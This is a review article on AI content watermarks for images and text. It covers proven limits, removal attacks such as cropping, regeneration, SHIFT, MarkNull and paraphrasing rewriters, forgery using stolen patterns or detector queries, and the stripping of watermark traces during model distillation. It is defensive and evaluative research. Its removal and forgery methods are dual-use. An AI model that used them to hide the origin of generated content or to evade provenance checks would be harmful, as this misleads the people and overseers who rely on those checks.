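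Francati and colleagues give a simple construction that works below the limit. One random string serves as both the key and the codeword, and the detector counts the positions where a candidate differs from it. With 10,000 bits, an unrelated string will differ in about 5,000 places, give or take 50. A detector that flags anything with at most 4,500 differences will still flag the codeword after any changes to 45% of its bits, and will almost never flag an unmarked string. The construction is impractical as a watermark because every output would carry the same string. Christ and Gunn's codes produce codewords that look random and tolerate error rates just as close to the limit, provided that the errors don't depend on the key.

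The proof makes no assumption about judging quality, but it also doesn't show that the attacker gets a useful result. A text with half its bits redrawn at random would be gibberish. The limit matters in practice if some edit can change that many bits of the code and leave the content intact.

### A small crop with a large effect

Francati and colleagues looked for such an edit against the watermark of Gunn, Zhao and Song. They used Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator that turns an array of 16,384 random numbers, called the latent, into a picture. The watermark uses the bits of a pseudorandom codeword to set the sign of each number, but not its size. To detect the mark, the operator runs the generator approximately in reverse and reads the signs. About 10% of them are wrong even in an unedited picture, and a decoder then tries to correct the errors.

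Most edits didn't remove the mark, even when they visibly damaged the picture.

| Edit | Effect on the picture | Signs flipped | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a little red to every pixel | Slightly redder | Under 10% | Detected |
| Add a large constant to all colours | Washed out | 12% | Detected |
| Save as a JPEG at 15% quality | Heavy visible damage | 32% | Detected |
| Crop 15 pixels from each side and enlarge to the original size | Almost none | About 48% in the example shown | Lost |

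The crop reduced a 512 × 512 pixel picture to 482 × 482 before the enlargement. In more than a thousand trials, close to half the signs flipped and the decoder failed every time. The attacker needed no key, detector access or special software. A change that is hard to see can therefore flip many signs, and the JPEG result shows that a more visible change can flip few.

Francati and colleagues attribute the effect to resampling the whole picture, but another of their tests suggests that resampling alone isn't enough. Shrinking the picture to 312 × 312 pixels and enlarging it again also recalculates every pixel, yet it flipped only about 12% of the signs. Cropping and enlarging probably flips more signs because it also moves the picture's content. Each position in the latent corresponds to a block of 8 × 8 pixels, and content near the edge moves by up to 15 pixels, or almost two blocks. The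 detector then compares each sign with the wrong bit of the codeword.

If so, the crop hasn't destroyed the mark the way the proof's random string does. A detector that tried several scales and positions might realign the pattern, although each extra attempt would raise the false positive rate. The test shows that an ordinary edit can push this detector to the theoretical limit, but not that every image watermark will fail under the same edit.

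### Attackers who can query the detector

Many guarantees also assume that attackers can't use the detector. That assumption is becoming less realistic, since Google gives the public access to its SynthID detector and Anthropic has announced a detection service for its text watermark. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) cites both as reasons to plan for attackers who can query the detector.

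Their scheme addresses a weakness in marks stored in the signs of the latent. Such a mark can be easy to remove even if it is undetectable, because an attacker can estimate the latent from the picture and flip the signs of the numbers closest to zero with very little change. Suppose the attacker wants to flip 30% of 16,384 signs, and we measure the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Random noise would require a total change of about 176, while pushing the numbers closest to zero just past it requires about 15.

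In 2025, Lee, Chang and two co-authors proposed hiding the signs behind a secret rotation of the latent, so that attackers wouldn't know which directions to push in. The new paper describes an attack that breaks this defence. The attacker adds random noise to a marked latent many times, submits all the versions at once and keeps those that the detector no longer flags. The noise in those versions leans slightly towards the secret directions, which a standard statistical method can then extract. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, this took about 268 million queries and 23 hours on five graphics processors. An attacker with 1,000 accounts, each allowed 1,000 queries a day, would need about nine months, but one with a leaked or reverse-engineered detector would face no query limit. Once the attacker knows the rotation, every later removal takes little effort.

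The new scheme adds a second rotation, which is different for every picture and acts on half of the latent. The other half carries a random number, encoded with a pseudorandom code, and the detector uses this number to rebuild the second rotation. The half with the second rotation is designed to fail first as noise increases. The detector's answers therefore depend almost entirely on a rotation that the operator never uses again, and they reveal almost nothing about the permanent one.

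Lee and Chang prove that no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than someone who adds random noise √2 (about 1.4) times as large. The factor arises because an attacker might be able to concentrate all the change on one half of the latent. The guarantee is relative, so if random noise of that size removes the mark, an attacker may be able to remove it too. It rests on several assumptions:

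- The pseudorandom code and the other cryptographic components are secure.
- The half with the permanent rotation tolerates a sufficiently larger share of errors than the other half. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 the required gap is about 3.7 percentage points, and with a 512-bit message the measured tolerances were 31% and 26%.
- The attacker's limit applies to distance in the latent, not to visible change in the picture.
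- The attacker submits all queries in one batch, before seeing any answers.

An attacker who chooses each query based on earlier answers could probably learn one picture's rotation and use it to isolate the permanent rotation. Lee and Chang leave this case open. Such an attack is harder to spread over many accounts because each query depends on the previous answer. Christ and colleagues' code is secure even against attackers who know the key, but only if they change a limited number of symbols. An attacker could exceed that limit by making tiny changes to a latent that flip many signs.

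Lee and Chang also tested the scheme on pictures. They report that the mark survived regeneration attacks, in which a generative model rebuilds the picture from a noisy version, at all three strengths they tried (50, 60 and 70 noise steps), but they give no recovery rates. They tested ordinary edits on 100 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1. The detector found the mark in 93% of these pictures after JPEG compression at 50% quality and in 96% after the strongest noise tested. When the mark also carried a 512-bit message, the rates were 91% and 92%.

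These tests didn't include cropping and enlarging. A rotation spreads errors out but doesn't reduce them. Neither half of the latent can tolerate errors in much more than 31% of its signs, so an edit that flips about 48% of the signs would probably remove this mark too.

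## How are image watermarks removed, and what does the image lose?

Proofs about limited edits assume a limit on how much an attacker can change an image. Real attackers have no such limit and need only an image that still serves their purpose. They can make ordinary edits, change the frequencies that carry the watermark, have another AI model rebuild the image, or disrupt the reverse calculation that some detectors depend on. Whether an attack counts as a success depends on how one measures what the image has lost.

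### Measuring the loss

The oldest measure, peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares two pictures pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the average squared difference between their pixel values, which run from 0 to 255. Higher is closer. If every value is off by 5, the PSNR is about 34 decibels, and if every value is off by 10, it is about 28.

PSNR penalises changes that nobody would notice, such as moving a detailed picture one pixel to the left, so researchers also use other measures. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and gives identical pictures a score of 1. LPIPS passes both pictures through a neural network and compares the network's internal activity, with 0 for identical pictures. CLIP similarity compares what the pictures depict, so two different photographs of a red bus on a bridge can score well. MUSIQ grades how good a picture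 looks without comparing it to the original.

An attack that redraws every leaf on a tree can score badly on PSNR but well on CLIP similarity and MUSIQ. A claim of "high quality" in a paper can therefore mean either that the picture is nearly identical to the original or that it is an equally good picture of the same thing.

### Ordinary edits and frequencies

Compression, blurring and shrinking discard fine detail, so a faint mark stored in that detail is lost too. Developers now design marks to withstand such edits. When Google DeepMind (2023) introduced SynthID, it said the mark would survive filters, colour changes and JPEG compression. In 2026, a faked picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell spread across several platforms as screenshots, and the detector still found the mark, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. The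 crop-and-enlarge test on signs in the latent showed that other marks are more fragile.

A more deliberate attack uses the fact that any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves make up the broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves make up edges and texture. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo argue that a robust watermark has to alter these waves. It can't change anything people would notice, and it can't depend on particular pixels, because it must survive cropping and shrinking. That leaves small changes in how brightness varies across the picture.

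The tool UnMarker looks for unusually strong frequencies in an image and distorts them. It needs no key, detector or knowledge of the watermarking scheme. In tests, it worked more than half the time on pictures from different AI models, including those marked with SynthID and Meta's Stable Signature, according to the University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes*. The 2025 research paper reports that semantic watermarks, which change the picture's structure, were detected at most 43% of the time after the attack.

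These figures don't support the university's statement that any image watermark can be removed. If a detector still catches 43% of attacked pictures, and each result is independent, someone who posts five of them has a 94% chance of having at least one flagged. *MARKNULL* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that UnMarker is also slow, taking more than ten minutes per picture, and calls it ineffective against marks placed in the random numbers from which a picture is generated. That paper presents a rival attack, and the Waterloo results suggest that "partly effective" would be fairer.

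Aistov, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weaknesses of Generative Image Watermarks against Latent Frequency Masking*, applied the frequency idea to the compressed representation that image generators use internally. They replaced part of the slow-wave content of that representation with random values, or with values from a regenerated copy, and then expanded it back into a picture. This removed or substantially weakened most of the six marks they tried. They also proved a limit on the damage:

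total pixel change ≤ compression error + L × change in the replaced part,

where L is the most that the expanding network can magnify a change. An attacker can therefore limit the damage by replacing less. The bound is only useful if L is fairly small, and it counts pixel differences, whether or not anyone could see them.

One scheme, Gaussian Shading, resisted the attack because its mark is spread over the whole representation. The attackers also had more access than UnMarker requires. They used the generator that had made the images, and for each scheme they tried 20 variants of the attack and kept the one that worked best against the detector.

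### Regeneration

Regeneration removes a watermark without finding it. The attacker adds noise to the image, or compresses it with a neural network, and then rebuilds it with a generative model that adds no watermark of its own. The model has learned what faces, streets and fabrics look like, so it can restore them from the damaged image. It has no information about the watermark, so it fills the gaps with ordinary detail.

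Zhao and colleagues gave this attack a guarantee in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, published in 2024. Suppose the mark has moved the picture a distance d from its unmarked original (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), and the attacker adds random noise with standard deviation s to every value. A detector with a false positive rate of f then finds the mark with probability at most

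1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − d/s),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The formula describes the best possible test for telling two noisy pictures apart. Rebuilding the picture afterwards can't help the detector, because the model works only from the noisy version.

At a false positive rate of 1%, noise equal to the distance (d/s = 1) limits detection to about 9%. Half as much noise limits it to 37%, and a quarter as much limits it to 95%.

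The bound requires a lot of noise because it holds even for a detector that can compare the image with the unmarked original. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If the mark shifts each of them by a single step, d is about 887. Noise of that size would be more than three times the full range from black to white and would destroy the picture completely. The attacker can add the noise to a compressed representation, which has fewer numbers to change, but d and s must still be of similar size. Attacks that leave a recognisable picture generally use far less noise, so they succeed more because real detectors are limited than because of the theorem.

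The guarantee also applies only to marks that make small changes. Tree-Ring, for example, writes a pattern of rings into the frequencies of the starting noise (the initial latent). This produces a different picture from the one the generator would otherwise have made, so d is large and the bound is useless. Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *SHIFT* that Tree-Ring's detection rate stays close to 100% after regeneration of the kind Zhao and colleagues used.

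Regeneration can be very effective against marks added to finished pictures. In *Vanishing Watermarks*, Guo, Kang and colleagues (2026) marked 500 photographs with three schemes designed for robustness (StegaStamp, TrustMark and VINE) and had Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open-weight generator, redraw them. They report that the detectors recovered almost none of the hidden messages. They also prove that the information a picture holds about its mark approaches zero as noise builds up. The information it holds about its subject also approaches zero, so the proof doesn't show which disappears first.

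Guo and colleagues point out that someone who uses an AI filter to improve a picture may accidentally erase its watermark.

### Breaking the path back to the starting noise

Watermarks in the starting noise survive simple regeneration, but detecting them requires running the generator in reverse. This works when generation is deterministic, meaning that the same starting noise always leads to the same image through the same steps, which the detector can approximately retrace.

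The SHIFT attack starts like regeneration, by adding some noise to the picture. It then rebuilds the picture with a method that adds fresh random noise at every step. The model keeps the result looking natural, so the scene survives, but the steps that produced the new picture differ from those that produced the original. When the detector works backwards from the new picture, it recovers numbers mostly unrelated to the original ones. If the signs of those numbers match the codeword only by chance, the watermark has reached the 50% limit that Francati and colleagues proved.

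Bao and colleagues tested nine schemes and removed 95% to 100% of the marks, with almost no loss in what they call semantic quality. The attack requires a public image model and about as much computing as any AI image edit. Their theorem compares the noise the detector recovers with noise unrelated to the mark, and it explains why fresh randomness matters when rebuilding the image, since a deterministic method can leave traces of the old path.

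Cao and colleagues took a related approach, devising a score for how closely a picture's compressed representation still depends on its starting noise. Their attack, MarkNull, alters the representation to lower that score while keeping the scene the same. A faster version, MarkNull-A, uses a network trained to make the change in one pass, which takes half a second per picture. The attacker never uses the detector and relies on a public model in place of the provider's. Across nine schemes, average bit accuracy (the share of the hidden message that the detector reads correctly) fell to 53.14%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

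The strength of this result depends on the detector's cutoff and on how much the schemes vary around the average. Suppose a mark carries 48 bits and the operator wants a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. The detector must then match at least 36 bits, or 75%. An image at 53% matches only 25 or 26, well below the cutoff. But the average would also be about 53.14% if eight schemes were at exactly 50% and the ninth at about 78%, and the detector would still catch most images marked with that ninth scheme.

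MarkNull also worked on watermarks added to finished images, including SynthID, for which Cao and colleagues report a 100% success rate. Their explanation fits these watermarks less well, since they have little to do with the starting noise. The attack may remove them simply because it compresses the image with a neural network and then rebuilds it.

### How the attacks compare

The largest public test was "Erasing the Invisible", a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference. Teams had to remove watermarks from pictures while keeping the quality high, and were told which scheme had produced the marks in only one of the two tracks. The winners, Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, report removing 95.7% of the marks with negligible loss of quality. When they knew the scheme, they adapted a compressing network to each picture and then restored the picture's colour and contrast. When they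 didn't know the scheme, they grouped the pictures by the traces visible in their pixels or frequencies, then regenerated them using noise suited to each group and captions from ChatGPT as a guide.

The second track is more informative because a provider might hope to benefit from keeping its watermarking scheme secret. The watermarks evidently left enough traces for the attackers to group similar images without being told which scheme had been used.

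The table lists the attacks with the clearest figures. The quality ratings come from Cao and colleagues, as do the times for UnMarker and MarkNull.

| Attack | Marks tested | Result | Picture quality | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnMarker | Several, including SynthID and Stable Signature | Success in more than 50% of tests | Medium | Over 10 minutes |
| SHIFT | Nine that rely on retracing the generator's path | 95–100% removed | Almost no loss in what the picture depicts | About as long as an ordinary AI edit |
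| MarkNull | Nine of various kinds | Average bit accuracy of 53.14% | High | 5–10 seconds |
| MarkNull-A | SynthID, among others | 100% success on SynthID | High | 0.5 seconds |

The rows aren't directly comparable because the researchers used different pictures, watermarks and definitions of success. Most of the figures come from the people who built the attack. Even so, the drop from ten minutes to half a second per picture is large enough to matter. Removing watermarks from a thousand pictures would take a week with the slower method and less than ten minutes with the faster one.

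Cao and colleagues also built a detector that looks for signs that a picture has been through their attack. A platform might use it to treat some apparently unmarked pictures with suspicion. But honest users also run pictures through AI filters, so signs of processing don't show deception as reliably as a watermark would show where a picture came from.

### Does a redrawn picture count?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangle and Drop*, argue that many removal scores are inflated. Turning up the noise or the regeneration makes any mark harder to read, but it does so partly by damaging the picture. They therefore build fidelity into the definition of success. An attack A on a marked picture x_w succeeds only if it weakens the mark and also satisfies

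d(A(x_w), x_c) ≤ τ,

where x_c is the unmarked original, d measures the visible difference and τ is the largest difference allowed.

Li and colleagues designed their own attack to meet this standard. A network learns to split a picture into a greyscale part that holds its structure and a second part that holds colour and faint leftover signals, including most of the watermark. The attacker discards most or all of the second part and has the network rebuild the picture from the rest. Li and colleagues tested the attack on seven watermarking schemes, using the same setting for all of them, and describe the removal as competitive, with high fidelity.

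Their definition suits an attacker who wants one particular picture, such as a thief selling an artist's work. It is too strict for a propagandist faking a politician's arrest, who can use any convincing picture. If regeneration changes the buttons on a policeman's coat, the fake is just as useful. Zhang and colleagues' definition, which requires only equal quality, fits this case better.

Removing a watermark can damage details that a deceiver needs. A regenerated face may no longer look like the politician, and the small print on a forged document may turn into nonsense. The harm depends on whether the attack damages the part of the picture that the deception relies on. PSNR averages over the whole picture, so an attack could ruin a face that fills 3% of the frame and still score well. To measure how useful removal is to a deceiver, researchers would have to ask people whether they recognise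 the person and believe the picture, much as some studies of text watermarks have asked people to judge essays.

### The dispute over SynthID

Watermark removal matters most for SynthID. Google says more than 180 billion pieces of content now carry this watermark, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), and partners such as OpenAI and Nvidia also use it.

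In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's AI watermarking system and said he or she could strip the mark from AI-generated images or insert it into others. Weatherbed (2026) reported in *Has Google’s AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* that Google denied the claim. Jones wrote in a column for the Australian business site SmartCompany that the developer had confused the detector without completely removing the mark.

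That would be enough for someone trying to deceive. The distinction still has some value to Google, because an improved detector might read what remains of the mark. Inserting the mark into a genuine photograph would be a separate problem, since it could make the photograph look fake.

At the end of July, Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) reported tests in which the mark resisted interference better than ordinary watermarks, according to 科技小蘑菇's *谷歌撤下最后一道护栏* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site iFeng. The iFeng article also reports that in August Google began letting Gemini app users turn off the visible watermark on generated pictures. Without it, a picture has only the hidden SynthID mark and a label in the file's metadata. A screenshot removes the label, and many platforms strip it automatically, so the hidden mark may be the only one left.

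The finding that SynthID is hard to break is compatible with the 100% success rate that Cao and colleagues report, because a mark can resist the edits most people would think of and still fail against software built to remove it. People who lack such software today may have it soon, since a removal network has to be trained only once and anyone can then run it.

Google fully released its detector to the public on 7 October 2026 (Romero, 2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*). Attackers can therefore check whether a removal has worked and try again if it hasn't. None of the attacks in the table depends on this check, but with it, a method that works half the time would nearly always succeed eventually, provided that repeated attempts on the same image give different results.

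Google can't respond just by making the detector more sensitive, because that would flag more genuine pictures. Two weeks after the release, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, reported that the tool had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google then updated the detector. Five cases are too few to estimate the false positive rate well, and a warning could be correct but unexpected if someone had used AI to edit a real photograph. But each disputed warning gives people a reason to dismiss later ones.

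### Matching pictures to records

Instead of hiding a signal in its images, a provider could also compare a suspicious picture with records of what its model has generated. *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) presents such a method for authors who want to prove that a picture is theirs.

1. The author registers a public identifier.
2. Software combines the identifier, the prompt, the model's settings and some random bits, and feeds them into a public hash function. The output determines the starting noise.
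3. The generator makes the picture, and the author keeps a record of the inputs.
4. If a dispute arises, the author hands over the record and an adjudicator generates the picture again.
5. The adjudicator compares it with the disputed picture and estimates how likely a randomly generated picture would be to match as closely.

A forger would need to find inputs that happen to produce a close match. Because the hash function scrambles its inputs, the forger can do no better than try them at random. Lee and colleagues tested the method on two versions of Stable Diffusion and found that the chance of success per attempt could be kept to at most 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion, even after compression, added noise, changes of shape or position, and regeneration. That chance is too small to measure directly, so the researchers estimated it from a modest number of samples. The estimate assumes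 a rate at which very close matches become rarer, which they support with evidence from the models' design.

The picture contains no extra pattern to erase, so an attacker has to make it less similar to the one on record. That means changing what the picture shows, which most of the attacks above are designed to avoid.

But a deceiver won't volunteer a record, so a provider that wanted to trace fakes would have to keep the records and make the comparisons itself. False matches might not be the main obstacle. If the 2⁻⁵⁰ chance of a false match held for every comparison, searching 180 billion records would produce about 0.00016 false matches on average. At two bytes for each of the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion 2.1 latent, those records would take up about six petabytes, which a large company could probably afford to store.

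Other requirements are harder to meet. In an authorship dispute, the author also tells the adjudicator how to line up the two pictures, whereas a provider would have to work out any cropping or rotation while searching billions of records. It would hold a record of everything its users had ever made. It would also need a rule for edited photographs, because a picture that a user uploaded and lightly retouched will resemble the stored result whether or not the disputed copy ever passed through the model. The method covers only pictures made on the provider's own servers, since someone who runs an open-weight generator at home has no reason to send anyone a record.

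## How are text watermarks removed, and does copying a model remove them too?

An image watermark can shift hundreds of thousands of pixel values by amounts too small to see. A text watermark has much less room, because a chatbot's answer may have only 200 tokens and the smallest possible change is to replace one token with another. This also makes every edit by an attacker visible to readers, although they may not mind it.

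A text watermark has little room to influence word choice where only one word fits, as with "Obama" after "Barack". Factual passages and code therefore carry a weaker signal than some other kinds of text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Text that the model only proofread carries very little signal, because nearly all the words are the human writer's.

Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, give a formula for schemes that use the key to steer the random draw of each token. Their detector adds up a score for every token, and an unmarked text of T tokens scores T on average. A marked text scores on average at least

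T + (π²/6 − 1) × H,

where H is the text's entropy, a measure of how much choice the model had. If each of 200 tokens was a toss-up between two equally likely words, H is about 139, and the marked text should score at least 89 points above the unmarked average. The standard deviation is about 14, so the mark is obvious. With a tenth as much choice per token, the guaranteed excess is only about 9 points, which is well within chance variation.

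Short answers are therefore hard to identify even before anyone edits them. On 6,000 questions in five languages, with answers averaging about 150 tokens, TextSeal's detector identified 63.3% of watermarked answers at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) report in *TextSeal2* that the detection rate for 100-token answers is 8 to 22 percentage points higher with its successor than with TextSeal.

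The best-known scheme in use is SynthID-Text, which Google built into Gemini. It chooses each token by a tournament. For each round, a key and the preceding few tokens assign a random 0 or 1 to every token in the vocabulary. The model draws a batch of candidates from its usual probabilities, and the scheme compares them in pairs, choosing a 1 over a 0, until one is left to go into the text. Marked text therefore has more 1s than chance would produce. Claude's watermark is a version of this scheme. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company extended its own marking to text in the EU in October 2026.

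### Rewriting the text

Paraphrasing works because the signal depends on exact sequences of tokens. In TextSeal, a token's score depends on that token and the three before it. If a rewrite keeps a random 80% of the tokens, all four tokens in a sequence survive with probability 0.8⁴, so about 41% of the signal is left. If it keeps half, about 6% is left.

*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) tested watermark removal on 1,000 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model. The answers averaged 360 tokens and carried a two-key watermark equivalent to TextSeal's. The attacker had a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, rephrase each answer once. With the detector set to a 0.1% false positive rate, 82% of the rephrased answers evaded detection. When the attacker instead replaced a random 10% of the words, only 6.7% did. Qwen2.5-3B is small enough to run on an ordinary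 laptop, so the rephrasing attack costs almost nothing.

In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five removal attacks on six watermarking schemes, including SynthID-Text. They counted a removal as useful only if an automatic judge gave the new text at least 3 points out of 5. The table shows their results for SynthID-Text, averaged over three open-weight models with 100 prompts each. The detectors' target false positive rate was 1%.

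| Attack | Marked texts detected before | Mark removed, among detected texts | Mark removed and quality acceptable, among all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model to rewrite the text | 97% | 89% | 82% |
| DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing | 97% | 78% | 65% |
| SIRA, which rewrites only suspicious passages | 97% | 86% | 57% |
| Search guided by a quality score | 95% | 85% | 44% |
| Token edits guided by the original model's probabilities | 96% | 95% | 29% |

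The simplest attack performed best when text quality was taken into account. The token-editing attack removed the most watermarks, but most of the texts it produced were too low in quality to pass. *Revealing Weaknesses in Text Watermarking Through Self-Information Rewrite Attacks* (2025) introduces SIRA, which looks for words that a separate model gives a low probability, since a watermark can act only where more than one word would fit. Those words probably also carry much of the content, which would explain why rewriting them often damages the text.

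No people judged these texts, and a score of 3 allows for some loss. *Vaporizer* (2026) reports that every successful removal caused some loss of meaning, readability or grammatical correctness. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark, and adds that it is then debatable whether the text is still AI-generated. That reply is weaker when a second AI does the rewriting, because a student who hands in the result still hasn't written it.

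### Learning the pattern, or training a rewriter

An attacker can also collect many watermarked texts and work out which words the watermark favours. *No free lunch in LLM watermarking* (Pang, 2024) describes an experiment in which this took 2.2 million tokens, or about 6,000 answers of the length Milis and colleagues used. The experiment attacked Kirchenbauer and colleagues' green-list scheme with a single key.

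Knowing the pattern helps removal only a little. Li and colleagues tried five attacks that use the pattern on four versions of the green-list scheme. The best, B4, trains a model to imitate the watermarked one and uses it to guide the rewriting. It removed the mark at acceptable quality in 60% to 83% of cases. The best attack that didn't use the pattern did so in 59% to 80%, and beat B4 on two of the four versions.

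The stolen pattern is far more useful for forgery, which means making text that the detector wrongly attributes to the watermarked model. The detector accepted 98% to 100% of the forgeries made by an attack called DE-MARK, and 47% to 64% were also of acceptable quality. Paraphrasing can't forge a watermark because it only weakens the signal.

A third approach is to train a rewriter to defeat watermarks. *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) describes how to do this without the provider's key. The attacker watermarks texts with substitute keys, paraphrases them, and checks the results with their own detector. The attacker then trains a small open-weight model to favor the paraphrases that lost the watermark and kept their quality. Milis and colleagues report that such rewriters evaded every scheme in the study with negligible loss of quality, and also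 worked on schemes they had not been trained on.

The measured success of RLCracker, a newer rewriter, depends heavily on the quality requirement. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) tested it on three watermarks that Qwen3-14B was prompted to add. RLCracker evaded detection about 98% of the time, compared with 37% to 55% for plain paraphrasing. When the researchers counted only rewrites that scored at least 4 for covering the original content, RLCracker's success rate fell to 26% to 38%, while the rate for plain paraphrasing hardly changed. RLCracker was designed for schemes that alter the choice of tokens, such as SynthID-Text, so it may do better against those.

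### Conflicts in the design

A defence against one of these attacks often makes another more effective. For example, a watermark can choose its favoured words based on one preceding token or several. The pattern is simple enough to learn with one token, but three tokens give far more combinations. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, going from one token to three cut DE-MARK's rate of useful removals from 42% to zero. But each edit also disturbs more scores when the context is longer, and DIPPER's rate rose from 59% to 80%.

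Using several keys makes a watermark harder to forge but can also make it easier to remove. Pang found that forgery with a stolen pattern succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three, and almost never against more than seven. But an attacker can send the same prompt many times and count which word comes next. The marks from different keys largely cancel out, as they do when an attacker averages several watermarked models, so the counts approach the model's unmarked probabilities. With more than seven keys, choosing words according to these counts removed the mark over 97% of the time. The provider can limit how often a user may repeat a prompt, but an attacker can get around the limit by using many accounts.

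A watermark that survives editing also lets an attacker pass off altered text as the model's own. Pang had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in marked passages to make them false. The detector still flagged 94% of them, which would make the model's developer look responsible for the errors. A mark that disappeared after any edit would prevent this, but it would also be trivial to remove.

A public detector helps attackers as well as honest readers, and how much it helps attackers depends on what it returns. Milis and colleagues measured this for the two-key mark.

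| What the attacker sees | Removal by rephrasing | Removal by changing up to 10% of words | Forgery by changing up to 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.0% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Yes or no | 92.9% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
| A score for every token | 99.5% | 97.8% | 48.3% |

If a watermark detector gives only a yes-or-no answer, the attacker mainly learns when to stop editing. Token scores show exactly which words to change. An overall score reveals nearly as much, because the attacker can change one word and see how the score moves.

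Milis and colleagues propose publishing a detector for one of the two keys and keeping the other private. An attacker who edits text to change the public score weakens or strengthens only that half of the signal, so the provider can treat a large gap between the halves as evidence of tampering. This catches crude attacks, but an attacker who could see the public score and adjusted the rephrasing accordingly got 98.7% of texts past both tests, compared with 80.7% for a plain paraphrase. Careful forgeries passed both tests 44.7% of the time. These results support using a detector that returns only yes or no, whether or not the provider splits the key.

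Pang suggests adding random noise to the detector's score. In one test this reduced forgery to zero and lowered the detector's accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%, but it gave less protection against removal. For now, Anthropic limits access to its text detector to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and some business customers, according to *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

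### Copying the model

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If the teacher's text carries a watermark, the student learns to favour the same words after the same contexts, so its own text carries a trace of the watermark. A company could use that trace to show that a competitor had copied its model. Even a faint trace may be enough, because the company can collect as much text from the student as it likes.

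Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, tested whether a student could gain the teacher's abilities without the trace. They had GLM-4-9b-chat write 200,000 marked questions and answers, and trained two smaller models on them. They then compared three ways of removing the trace:

- Paraphrase the training data with DIPPER.
- Learn the watermark's pattern first, by comparing the student's word probabilities before and after training, and paraphrase the data so as to avoid the favoured words.
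- Train on the marked data as it is, and subtract the learned pattern from the student's word scores whenever it writes.

The table gives results for the student Llama-7b and a version of SynthID-Text in which one preceding token determines the favoured words. The p-value is the probability that an unmarked sample of 30,000 tokens would, by chance, look at least as marked as the text being tested. MT-Bench tests writing, reasoning and other skills, and is scored out of 10. The preparation times are averages over several watermark settings, on eight high-end graphics processors.

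| Student | p-value | MT-Bench score | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 2.64 | – |
| Trained on marked text | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.24 | – |
| Trained on paraphrased text | 0.015 | 3.05 | 31.8 hours |
| Trained on text paraphrased to avoid the pattern | 0.45 | 2.84 | 37.1 hours |
| Trace neutralised as the student writes | 0.044 | 4.12 | 3.6 hours |

Paraphrasing the data erased about three quarters of the student's gain on MT-Bench, probably because DIPPER writes worse than the teacher. Neutralising the trace removed less than a tenth of the gain and was also the quickest to prepare. It works because the watermark depends only on the last token or two, while knowledge depends on the wider context. Averaging the student's changes over many passages that end in the same word therefore leaves mostly the watermark.

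Pan and colleagues call this removal thorough, but a little of the mark seems to remain. The p-value after neutralisation fell from 0.15 with 10,000 tokens to 0.044 with 30,000. If the trend continued, about 100,000 tokens would bring it down to 0.001. Part of the fall may come from a flaw in the test, since the p-value for an unmarked student also fell, from 0.42 to 0.31. Neutralisation also leaves the student's weights unchanged, so if its developer published them, anyone could run the student without the correction and look for the mark.

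Student models often did not inherit the watermark, so there was nothing to remove. Pan and colleagues found no trace of SynthID-Text in the student, even in a million tokens, when the two preceding tokens determined the favoured words. The green-list mark was still detectable with two preceding tokens but disappeared with three. A longer context therefore protects the pattern from theft but also makes the mark harder to pass on. Training on equal amounts of data from a green-list teacher and a SynthID-Text teacher also made both marks much fainter, although tests could still detect them.

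One response is to put the mark in the model's behaviour, where rewording is less likely to remove it. *Asking Back* (2026) tests marks based on how a model interacts with its users. Across 63 student models, these marks transferred at 45% to 89% of the teacher's strength, depending on the student's family. But an attacker can notice these marks more easily than a shift in word frequencies, and could filter them out of the training data.

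Better tests can also find traces that older ones miss. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) calculate the direction in which training on a suspect model's text would change a small unmarked model. They compare this with the directions produced by fresh text from the teacher, marked with the real key or with one of many decoy keys. If the real key's direction matches better than almost all the decoys' directions, the suspect probably learned from the teacher's marked text.

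They tested this on 1,200 student models trained on mathematical reasoning from a teacher with a TextSeal watermark. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the new test identified 79% of students when the mark used its shortest context and 45% when it used its longest. The older test, which counts favoured words, identified 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. A student may therefore still carry a mark that Pan and colleagues' measure doesn't detect.

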